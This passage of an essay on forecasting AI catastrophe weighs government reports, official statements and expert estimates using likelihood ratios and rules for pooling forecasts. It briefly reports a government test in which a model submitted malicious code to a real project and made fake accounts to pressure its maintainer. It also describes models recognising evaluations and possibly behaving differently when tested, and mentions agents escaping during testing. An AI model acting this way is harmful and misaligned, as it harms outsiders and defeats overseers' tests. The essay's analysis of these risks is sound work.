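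A Chinese-led report is a more independent check. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation backed by the Chinese government, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) in November. Its drafters worked mainly at Chinese institutions. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and several foreign experts also contributed, and one of those experts, at the University of Cambridge, helped to lead the project. The report describes crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing dangers, and catastrophic and existential risks, including loss of control and self-replication, as "insufficiently understood" and in need of forward-looking assessment.

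The contributors say they do not speak for any country. But Chinese companies and state-linked institutes would probably not put their names to a report on existential risk if Beijing regarded the whole subject as American propaganda. The report is therefore some evidence that the foreign ministry objected more to talk of a Chinese threat than to the idea of dangerous AI. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because its contributors had presumably read many of the same Western studies.

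The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters, and the World Internet Conference left out military AI as beyond its research focus. Their silence about AI in weapons or nuclear command is therefore not evidence that these uses are safe.

### What a government tester can see

The UK AI Security Institute has an advantage over committees that review published research, because its staff run the models themselves, often before release. In July 2026 they gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking test with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

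Its researchers then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. In some runs, they told the model that the target was a real person who was not part of the test. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model, when asked separately, often described such an attack as harmful. A belief that the target was imaginary or the attack harmless therefore does not fully explain the attacks.

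This is good evidence about how one model behaves without its usual safeguards. The institute was also admitting, against its own interest, that its test had reached an outsider. In general it has reasons to be tactful, because companies give it early access voluntarily and it belongs to a government department that also promotes the technology industry. It also has some reason to find danger, since a testing body that never found any would struggle to defend its budget. But other people can check a described experiment more easily than an official's opinion.

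Good results from such tests are becoming harder to interpret. The institute reported in December that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a dangerous model behaves well 90% of the time when it suspects a test and 30% of the time when it doesn't, while a safe model behaves well 98% of the time either way. The table uses these invented numbers for a reader who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous.

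| How often the model suspects a test | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 0.37 | 8.4% |
| 96% | 88% | 0.89 | 18.3% |

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a pass is now very weak evidence of safety, though it was once reassuring. It is far from certain that models do this, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. A failure is informative either way. The institute doesn't convert its results into a probability of catastrophe, which would require knowing far more than how models behave in tests.

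### What the US government did

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025 and issued a fuller one of his own in June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. This suggests that some officials thought a new model could do serious harm soon after release, though intelligence agencies would also want early access to a powerful hacking tool whether or not they feared it. The order fits a fear of misuse better than a fear of losing control, because access 30 days before release does little to protect against a model that escapes during training or internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

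On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to American technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Compared with the order, the forced withdrawal is better evidence that officials saw a danger, because it held back an American company in a race that the president says America must win.

Officials may have had other reasons, such as punishing Anthropic or gaining leverage over it after its quarrel with the Pentagon in February. But the government also asked OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, so a grudge is less likely to be the whole explanation. The choice of export controls suggests that officials worried about foreigners using the models. If they had feared an AI takeover, they would presumably have restricted Anthropic's own use of the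 models too, and kept the restrictions in place for longer than 19 days.

In posts on the same day, Trump called AI taking over the world a hoax and said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. His remarks and his government's acts can be consistent, because someone can believe both that AI helps hackers and that a takeover is fantasy. The withdrawal shows that "hoax" is a poor summary of how his government treats AI, though it doesn't prove that he secretly fears extinction.

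The White House accord of 29 September is harder to interpret. It is voluntary, so the government gave up little, and the companies had been asking for more oversight. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and signing it let the president show concerned voters that he was doing something. But if votes had been the only motive, the White House could have dropped the matter after 3 November. In December it announced that six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards to follow in January. This is modest evidence that some officials, though perhaps not the president, take the problem seriously.

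A government's precautions are better evidence of its beliefs when they burden its own companies. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the official code of practice for complying with it lists loss of control as one of them. Most of those makers are American, so Europe bears only part of the burden, though enough that European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, asked for a delay in 2025. No major government has yet set a lasting limit on how capable an AI its own companies may build. If a government did so while it was ahead, that would be much stronger evidence of its beliefs than any speech or voluntary agreement.

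### "If the danger were real, the government would say so"

Some people treat a government's silence as evidence of safety. It is evidence only if the government would probably recognise a real danger and probably announce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government that sees no danger still issues a warning 5% of the time, and that a reader who starts with a 10% probability that the danger is real hears no warning.

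| Type of government | Chance it recognises a real danger | Chance it speaks if it does | Likelihood ratio of silence | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed and frank | 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 1.1% |
| Well informed but secretive | 80% | 20% | 0.87 | 8.8% |
| Frank but poorly informed | 20% | 95% | 0.81 | 8.3% |

A government's silence about a danger is reassuring only if the government would detect the danger and would disclose it. Governments probably come close to meeting both conditions when a hurricane is approaching, because they have satellites and long experience, and gain nothing by keeping quiet. For AI, both conditions are doubtful. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Those with the expertise often have an economic or military reason to play down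 the danger.

Britain, the European Union and the UN have already issued warnings about AI, while the American president has denied the danger. Anyone who thinks a real danger would produce official warnings has to explain why the president's denial counts and these warnings don't. One could argue that the American government knows more because the leading AI companies are American, but that is a separate argument about secret information.

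### "Officials have secret information"

Some people assume that the president must have seen secret evidence that fears about AI are groundless, and others that governments are hiding how bad things are. For either inference to hold, secret evidence about catastrophic risk would have to exist, officials would have to possess it, the person speaking would have to know and understand it, and their public statement would have to reflect it.

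Officials surely have some secrets about AI. Intelligence agencies follow foreign AI programmes, and government testers see models before the public does. In early November, the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for early access, so outsiders can't tell how much it has learned. Secret evidence would mostly concern weapons, what models can do for hackers, and how far behind China is.

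Companies hold the most relevant secret information about loss of control. The UN panel says that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures the law requires. Few governments would hear of every accident. Of the 24 countries the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Governments also cannot have secret observations of models that nobody has built yet, which are the ones most people fear.

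American and British agencies share intelligence closely, yet Trump calls the danger a hoax and Burnham wants a global pact to contain it. If both had seen decisive secret evidence, they should have reached similar conclusions. More likely, no such evidence exists, or at least one of them hasn't seen it or isn't letting it guide what he says. In June, officials forced the models' withdrawal and then let them return in under three weeks, which suggests they had no decisive evidence either way. They would have had little reason to force the withdrawal if they had proof that the models were harmless, and they probably wouldn't have allowed the models back so soon if they had proof of imminent catastrophe.

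An official's access to secrets therefore adds weight to some claims and almost none to others. Trump's estimate that the United States leads China by about a year may well have come from a briefing, since agencies study such questions. His assurance that robots won't take over is a forecast about future machines, and he has given no sign that it came from a briefing.

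## Combining the sources in a forecast

A forecaster who has judged each survey, warning and official report separately must then combine them into one estimate. She can multiply her odds by each source's likelihood ratio only if the sources are independent, meaning that, whether the risk is high or low, one source's warning makes another's no more likely. People who speak about AI risk often repeat one another, so multiplying would count the same evidence several times.

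### Three warnings, or one warning three times

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% probability that the risk is "high", again meaning a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a 95% probability that it is "low", meaning a 1% chance. Her overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is then about 2%. She hears three warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.

| How the warnings are related | Combined likelihood ratio | 5% becomes | Chance of catastrophe |
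|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 29.6% | 6.6% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 | 13.0% | 3.5% |
| All repeat one source | 2 | 9.5% | 2.8% |

The middle row relies on a result from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For *n* sources, that number is

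effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two sources' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always make the same error. Three sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones, so the reader raises the ratio of 2 to the power of 1.5.

At that correlation, ten warnings are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of warnings is worth more than two. Even a thousand could therefore raise the reader's estimate only to about 17%. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call this result surprising, because people expect an extra expert to add more.

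The formula is an approximation that assumes every pair of sources is equally correlated, and it suits numerical estimates with bell-shaped errors better than yes-or-no warnings. Suppose there is an even chance that the three speakers are all repeating one source, and that otherwise they are independent, so their correlation is 0.5. If each speaker warns 80% of the time when the risk is high and 40% of the time when it is low, three warnings together have a ratio of 2.8, which matches the formula. But if the figures are 20% and 10%, warnings are rare enough that three at once are probably copies, so the combined ratio is only about 2.1 and the reader reaches 9.8% instead of 13%.

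A reader can't tell from the forecasts alone how correlated they are. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Somebody draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip come up heads, so each puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so the reader has to find out how the forecasters reached them.

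### Where dependence comes from

In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) distinguish three reasons why sources may agree: they used the same evidence, they talked to each other, or they have similar backgrounds. All three are common in the debate about AI. Many researchers have read the same few arguments and trained in the same methods. Some who warn of catastrophe, such as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, once worked closely together. People also cite one another's numbers, and the briefing for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included earlier estimates.

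A second opinion adds less when it rests on the same evidence as the first, but it can still add something. In an example from Pilditch and colleagues, a friend says there will be a storm tomorrow, which raises the listener's belief from 50% to 68%. If a second friend agrees, belief rises to 82% if the two read different weather forecasts, but only to 76% if they read the same one. The second report still helps in the latter case because it makes it less likely that the first friend misread the forecast. Similarly, a second AI researcher who accepts the same argument as the first gives some assurance that the first didn't misunderstand it, but none that its premises are true.

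Experts in other fields agree so often that a large panel may be only as informative as one or two independent experts. In a study described in Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising from the same five facts, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. In other studies the figure was 0.76 to 0.79 for doctors and 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models. If the *Time* forecasters' errors also had a correlation of 0.60, all 13 together were about as informative as 1.6 independent forecasters. Their errors were probably less correlated than their forecasts, since people who are right also agree with each other.

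Adding a somewhat weaker forecaster who thinks differently can therefore be better than adding another leading expert from the same circle. Broomell and Budescu credit this point to a 1978 model by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, in which the correlation between experts matters as much to a group's accuracy as the skill of its members. After hearing from several safety researchers in San Francisco, a forecaster would probably learn more from a superforecaster or a Chinese engineer than from another safety researcher.

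Nobody can measure the correlation between experts' errors about an AI catastrophe, because there are no outcomes to check their estimates against. A forecaster has to guess the correlation and should try more than one value.

### Averaging probabilities

When sources give probabilities instead of warnings, the forecaster has to choose how to average them. Suppose five people put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 50%. The forecaster can use the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the forecaster converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. The last two columns of the table show how the averages change if one person gives a more extreme answer.

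| Rule | The five forecasts | Lowest is one in a million, not 0.1% | Highest is 90%, not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.2% | 16.2% | 24.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.3% | 1.1% | 6.5% |

If one forecaster's estimate drops from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean of the group's estimates hardly changes. The geometric mean of odds counts the drop as a large change of opinion, which it is if the forecaster meant it. The median does not change if both estimates are below it.

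Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the right rule depends on what the average is for and on what the forecasters know. They think the mean suits a committee that wants a fair compromise, since it counts every member's number equally, but that it combines evidence poorly. For example, if all five forecasters learn something new with a likelihood ratio of 2, the mean of their revised forecasts is 23.7%, but applying the same ratio to the original mean of 16.2% gives 27.9%. The geometric mean of odds gives 8.2% in either order, and Dietrich and List consider it reasonable when forecasters have the same information but interpret it differently.

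But the laws of probability require the forecaster to use the mean if the five numbers come from five rival theories, exactly one of which is right, and she gives each theory a one in five chance. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If one engineer says a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a billion, the mean is 5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 95,000. Most people would stay off the bridge because the first engineer may be right.

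The median is useful when some answers are careless. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tried several ways of combining forecasts on AI Impacts' data about when machines will be able to do all human work. For nearly every year, many respondents' forecasts were practically 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero whatever the other answers are, so he couldn't use it without capping the extreme answers, and the result then depended on the cap. He preferred the median but had "very low" confidence that it was better than the mean. AI Impacts' question about extinction has the same problem, since its answers also ran from 0% to 100%.

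All three rules give an answer between the lowest forecast and the highest, which is too cautious if each forecaster has private evidence. Dietrich and List imagine climate experts who each reach 90% from separate information. Together they know more than any one of them, so their joint figure should be above 90%. The rule for this case multiplies the forecasters' odds instead of averaging them. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) calculate in *Jeffrey Pooling* that multiplying the odds for forecasts of 40% and 80% gives about 73%, compared with a mean of 60%.

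Multiplying is dangerous when forecasting AI risk because the result depends on each forecaster's prior, the probability they started from. If all five began at 50%, even the person who now says 25% has found evidence against a catastrophe, and multiplying gives about one in 5.6 million. It gives 2.3% if they all began at 5%, and 94% if they all began at 1%. Hardly anyone who gives an estimate of AI risk states their prior. Multiplying also assumes that none of the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

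Forecasting researchers often use a milder correction called extremizing, which makes an average more confident. The usual method moves the average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) instead recommends moving it away from the prior. The two methods can conflict for a rare event. Suppose experts started with a prior of 1% and now average 5%. A moderate correction multiplies the distance in log-odds by 1.5. Measuring that distance from 50%, as the usual method does, lowers the figure to 1.2%, while measuring it from the prior raises the figure to 10.7%. The second method makes more sense here, because the experts' evidence raised their estimates. But it helps only if they found different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends an ordinary average when their evidence largely overlaps.

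Experts on AI risk mostly share their evidence, so an ordinary average is safer than multiplying or extremizing. Choosing between the averages is harder. The mean is defensible if the forecaster thinks either the worried experts or the sceptics have basically the right picture, but she can't tell which. The geometric mean of odds is better if she thinks they all have roughly the right picture and differ in judgement, and the median is better if she suspects some of them didn't think hard. She should choose the rule before seeing the result, since the choice alone can move her answer from about 4% to 16%.

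### Whether to trust one's own judgement

A forecaster who treats other people's opinions as data may also have studied the arguments herself and reached a view that some of the experts reject. Philosophers disagree about how far she should then move toward the experts' view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study of disagreement as "a mere infant" compared with many other subjects.

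David Christensen and Adam Elga defend the conciliatory view, which holds that a person who disagrees with someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence should move a long way towards that person's opinion. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason to think that the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident in their answers.

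Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that favouring your own answer over that of an equally skilled person leads to an absurd result. Suppose two such people disagree many times and never learn who was right. If one of them could reasonably favour her own answer each time, she could eventually conclude, merely from their disagreements, that the other had made most of the mistakes and that she was the better judge.

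Thomas Kelly defended the steadfast view, on which a person who has judged the evidence correctly may keep her opinion when an equal disagrees. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, and one person says 20% while the other says 80%. If both should move to 50%, the evidence they started with no longer matters, and the person who misread it is as reasonable as the one who read it correctly. Kelly later accepted that another person's opinion is some evidence, but held that the original evidence still counts. His view is hard to apply in practice because the person who misread the evidence also thinks she read it correctly.

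Critics of the conciliatory view say it would make people suspend judgement on every important question, because intelligent people disagree about all of them. Elga replies that in large disputes the two sides usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither has independent grounds for considering the other equally reliable. The dispute about AI fits this description, since worried experts and sceptics also disagree about how quickly the world changes and how much to trust long arguments. But a forecaster who used this reply freely could easily dismiss anyone with a different outlook, and would learn only from people who already agreed with her.

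The conciliatory view also has trouble with disagreement about itself. If Elga meets an equally able philosopher who holds the steadfast view, then by his own rule he should become less confident in that rule. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) concludes that people should move toward a peer's opinion on many subjects, but not on how to handle disagreement.

A forecaster can avoid two mistakes without settling this dispute. The first is to downgrade an expert only after hearing that he disagrees with her. She should decide how reliable he is on the question before looking at his answer, which meets Elga's objection. The second is to assume that his expertise on one question extends to others. He may know more than she does about how models behave, but she may be a better judge of a claim about treaties or probabilities.

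The other mistake is to count an argument twice. Suppose she starts at 5% and gives Amodei's published argument a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises her estimate to 9.5%. If she gives his belief in the argument another ratio of 2, she reaches 17.4%. But he believes it largely for the reasons she has already counted. His agreement adds only any evidence he has seen that she hasn't, and some assurance that she didn't miss a flaw. If that is worth a ratio of 1.2, her estimate should be about 11%.

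### Experts who defer to each other

The advice to move toward other people's estimates works less well when everybody has already followed it. Suppose four experts privately estimate the risk at 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, then discuss it and each adopt the average of 19%. In a survey taken afterwards, all four say 19%. This apparent consensus contains no more evidence than the original average, and it hides how much they had disagreed. If three of them had instead copied the fourth without ever studying the question, a reader who deferred to all four would be relying on one person's judgment.

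Expert agreement about AI is still some evidence when experts defer to one another, unless they defer completely and have no skill in choosing whom to follow. An expert who knows the field may be able to tell a careful researcher from a careless one, so the choice of whom to follow carries some information. Deference is, however, a reason to ask what experts thought before they heard from others. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, the forecasts that participants made alone are better evidence of independent opinion than their final ones.

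Summaries make it harder to allow for overlap between sources. Pilditch and colleagues consider a listener who never meets the two friends with weather forecasts and hears only from a third person who has spoken to both. She can't tell how much weight to give his report without knowing how he allowed for the overlap between their forecasts. Readers of a newspaper article about "growing alarm among experts" or a panel's consensus statement are in the same position.

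Forecasters can publish two figures, one from their own reading of the evidence and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. Later readers can then combine the first figure from each forecaster without counting the same expert's opinion more than once.

### A procedure

A forecaster can bring all this together in six steps.

1. Name the exact question, including the outcome and the date. If the statement answers another question, such as whether current models are safe, use it for that one.
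2. Ask what the speaker can see that others can't. Access to unreleased models helps with some claims and hardly at all with others.
3. Estimate the likelihood ratio, paying most attention to how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if the claim were false.
4. Check the speaker's record on this question, or on the nearest one that has an answer. If it is poor or missing, move the ratio towards 1.
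5. Discount for dependence on anything already counted, including arguments the forecaster has judged for herself. With a correlation of 0.5, a second source raises the effective number from 1 to 1.33, so it deserves about a third of its full weight. To give a source a third of its weight, raise its ratio to the power of 1/3.
6. Update the odds, then repeat the calculation with other inputs that a reasonable person might choose.

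The third step is the most important and the one people skip most often. They tend to ask whether an honest person would give the warning if the danger were real, but forget to ask whether they would have heard it even if there were no danger.

### One warning and one reassurance

Amodei has put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. This estimate is about the right question, though it has no date, and it is close to what "high" means here. He can see how fast Anthropic's unreleased models are improving, but he can't see how later ones will behave or whether governments will cooperate. He might well have said the same if the risk were low, because people who feared AI were more likely than others to found a company like his. When he has predicted dates for AI's abilities, they have tended to be too early, and he has no track record on catastrophe. Other researchers also give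 many of his reasons, and the reader may already have counted their opinions.

President Trump said in September 2026 that he had no concerns about extinction. His statement also addresses the question being forecast, but his secret briefings probably add little evidence on it. He has no record of forecasting AI, and he would probably have said the same if the risk were high, since he readily dismisses other well-supported warnings. His adviser David Sacks has made similar statements, so the president's view deserves less weight from a reader who has already counted Sacks's.

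In the table, three readers who all start at 5% apply the procedure to each statement. The probabilities are guesses, chosen to cover the range a reasonable person might defend.

| Statement | Reader | Chance of it if risk is high | Chance of it if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Weight kept after discounting | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's warning | Distrustful | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | One third | 5.1% |
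| Amodei's warning | Moderate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | Half | 6.1% |
| Amodei's warning | Trusting | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 | All | 13.6% |
| Trump's reassurance | Distrustful | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | One third | 5.0% |
| Trump's reassurance | Moderate | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 | Half | 4.7% |
| Trump's reassurance | Trusting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | All | 2.7% |

A reader who moderately trusts both Amodei and Trump ends at 5.7%, barely above where she began. One who trusts Amodei and distrusts Trump ends at 13.6%, and one who does the opposite ends at 2.7%. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 2.1%, 3.6% and 1.5%, respectively. The last two estimates differ by a factor of more than two, although both readers heard the same statements and started from the same prior.

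The trusting reader's inputs need the most defence. Giving Amodei's warning a ratio of 3 assumes that he would probably have said something milder if the risk were low. Giving it full weight also assumes that he relies mainly on evidence she hasn't already counted, which may be true if what he has seen inside Anthropic changed his mind. Giving Trump's reassurance a ratio of 0.53 assumes that he would have had an even chance of admitting a high risk, which is hard to reconcile with how he talks about other dangers.

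A reader's starting point affects the result more than either statement does. With the moderate inputs for both men, a reader who began at 1% would end at 1.2%, and one who began at 20% would end at 22%. These readers would put the chance of catastrophe at 1.2% and 5.3%, a wider gap than the one between a reader who trusts only Amodei and one who trusts only Trump. The result also depends on what "low" means. If it meant 0.1% instead of 1%, the moderate reader who began at 5% would put the chance of catastrophe at 1.2% instead of 2.1%, even though her view of both speakers was the same.
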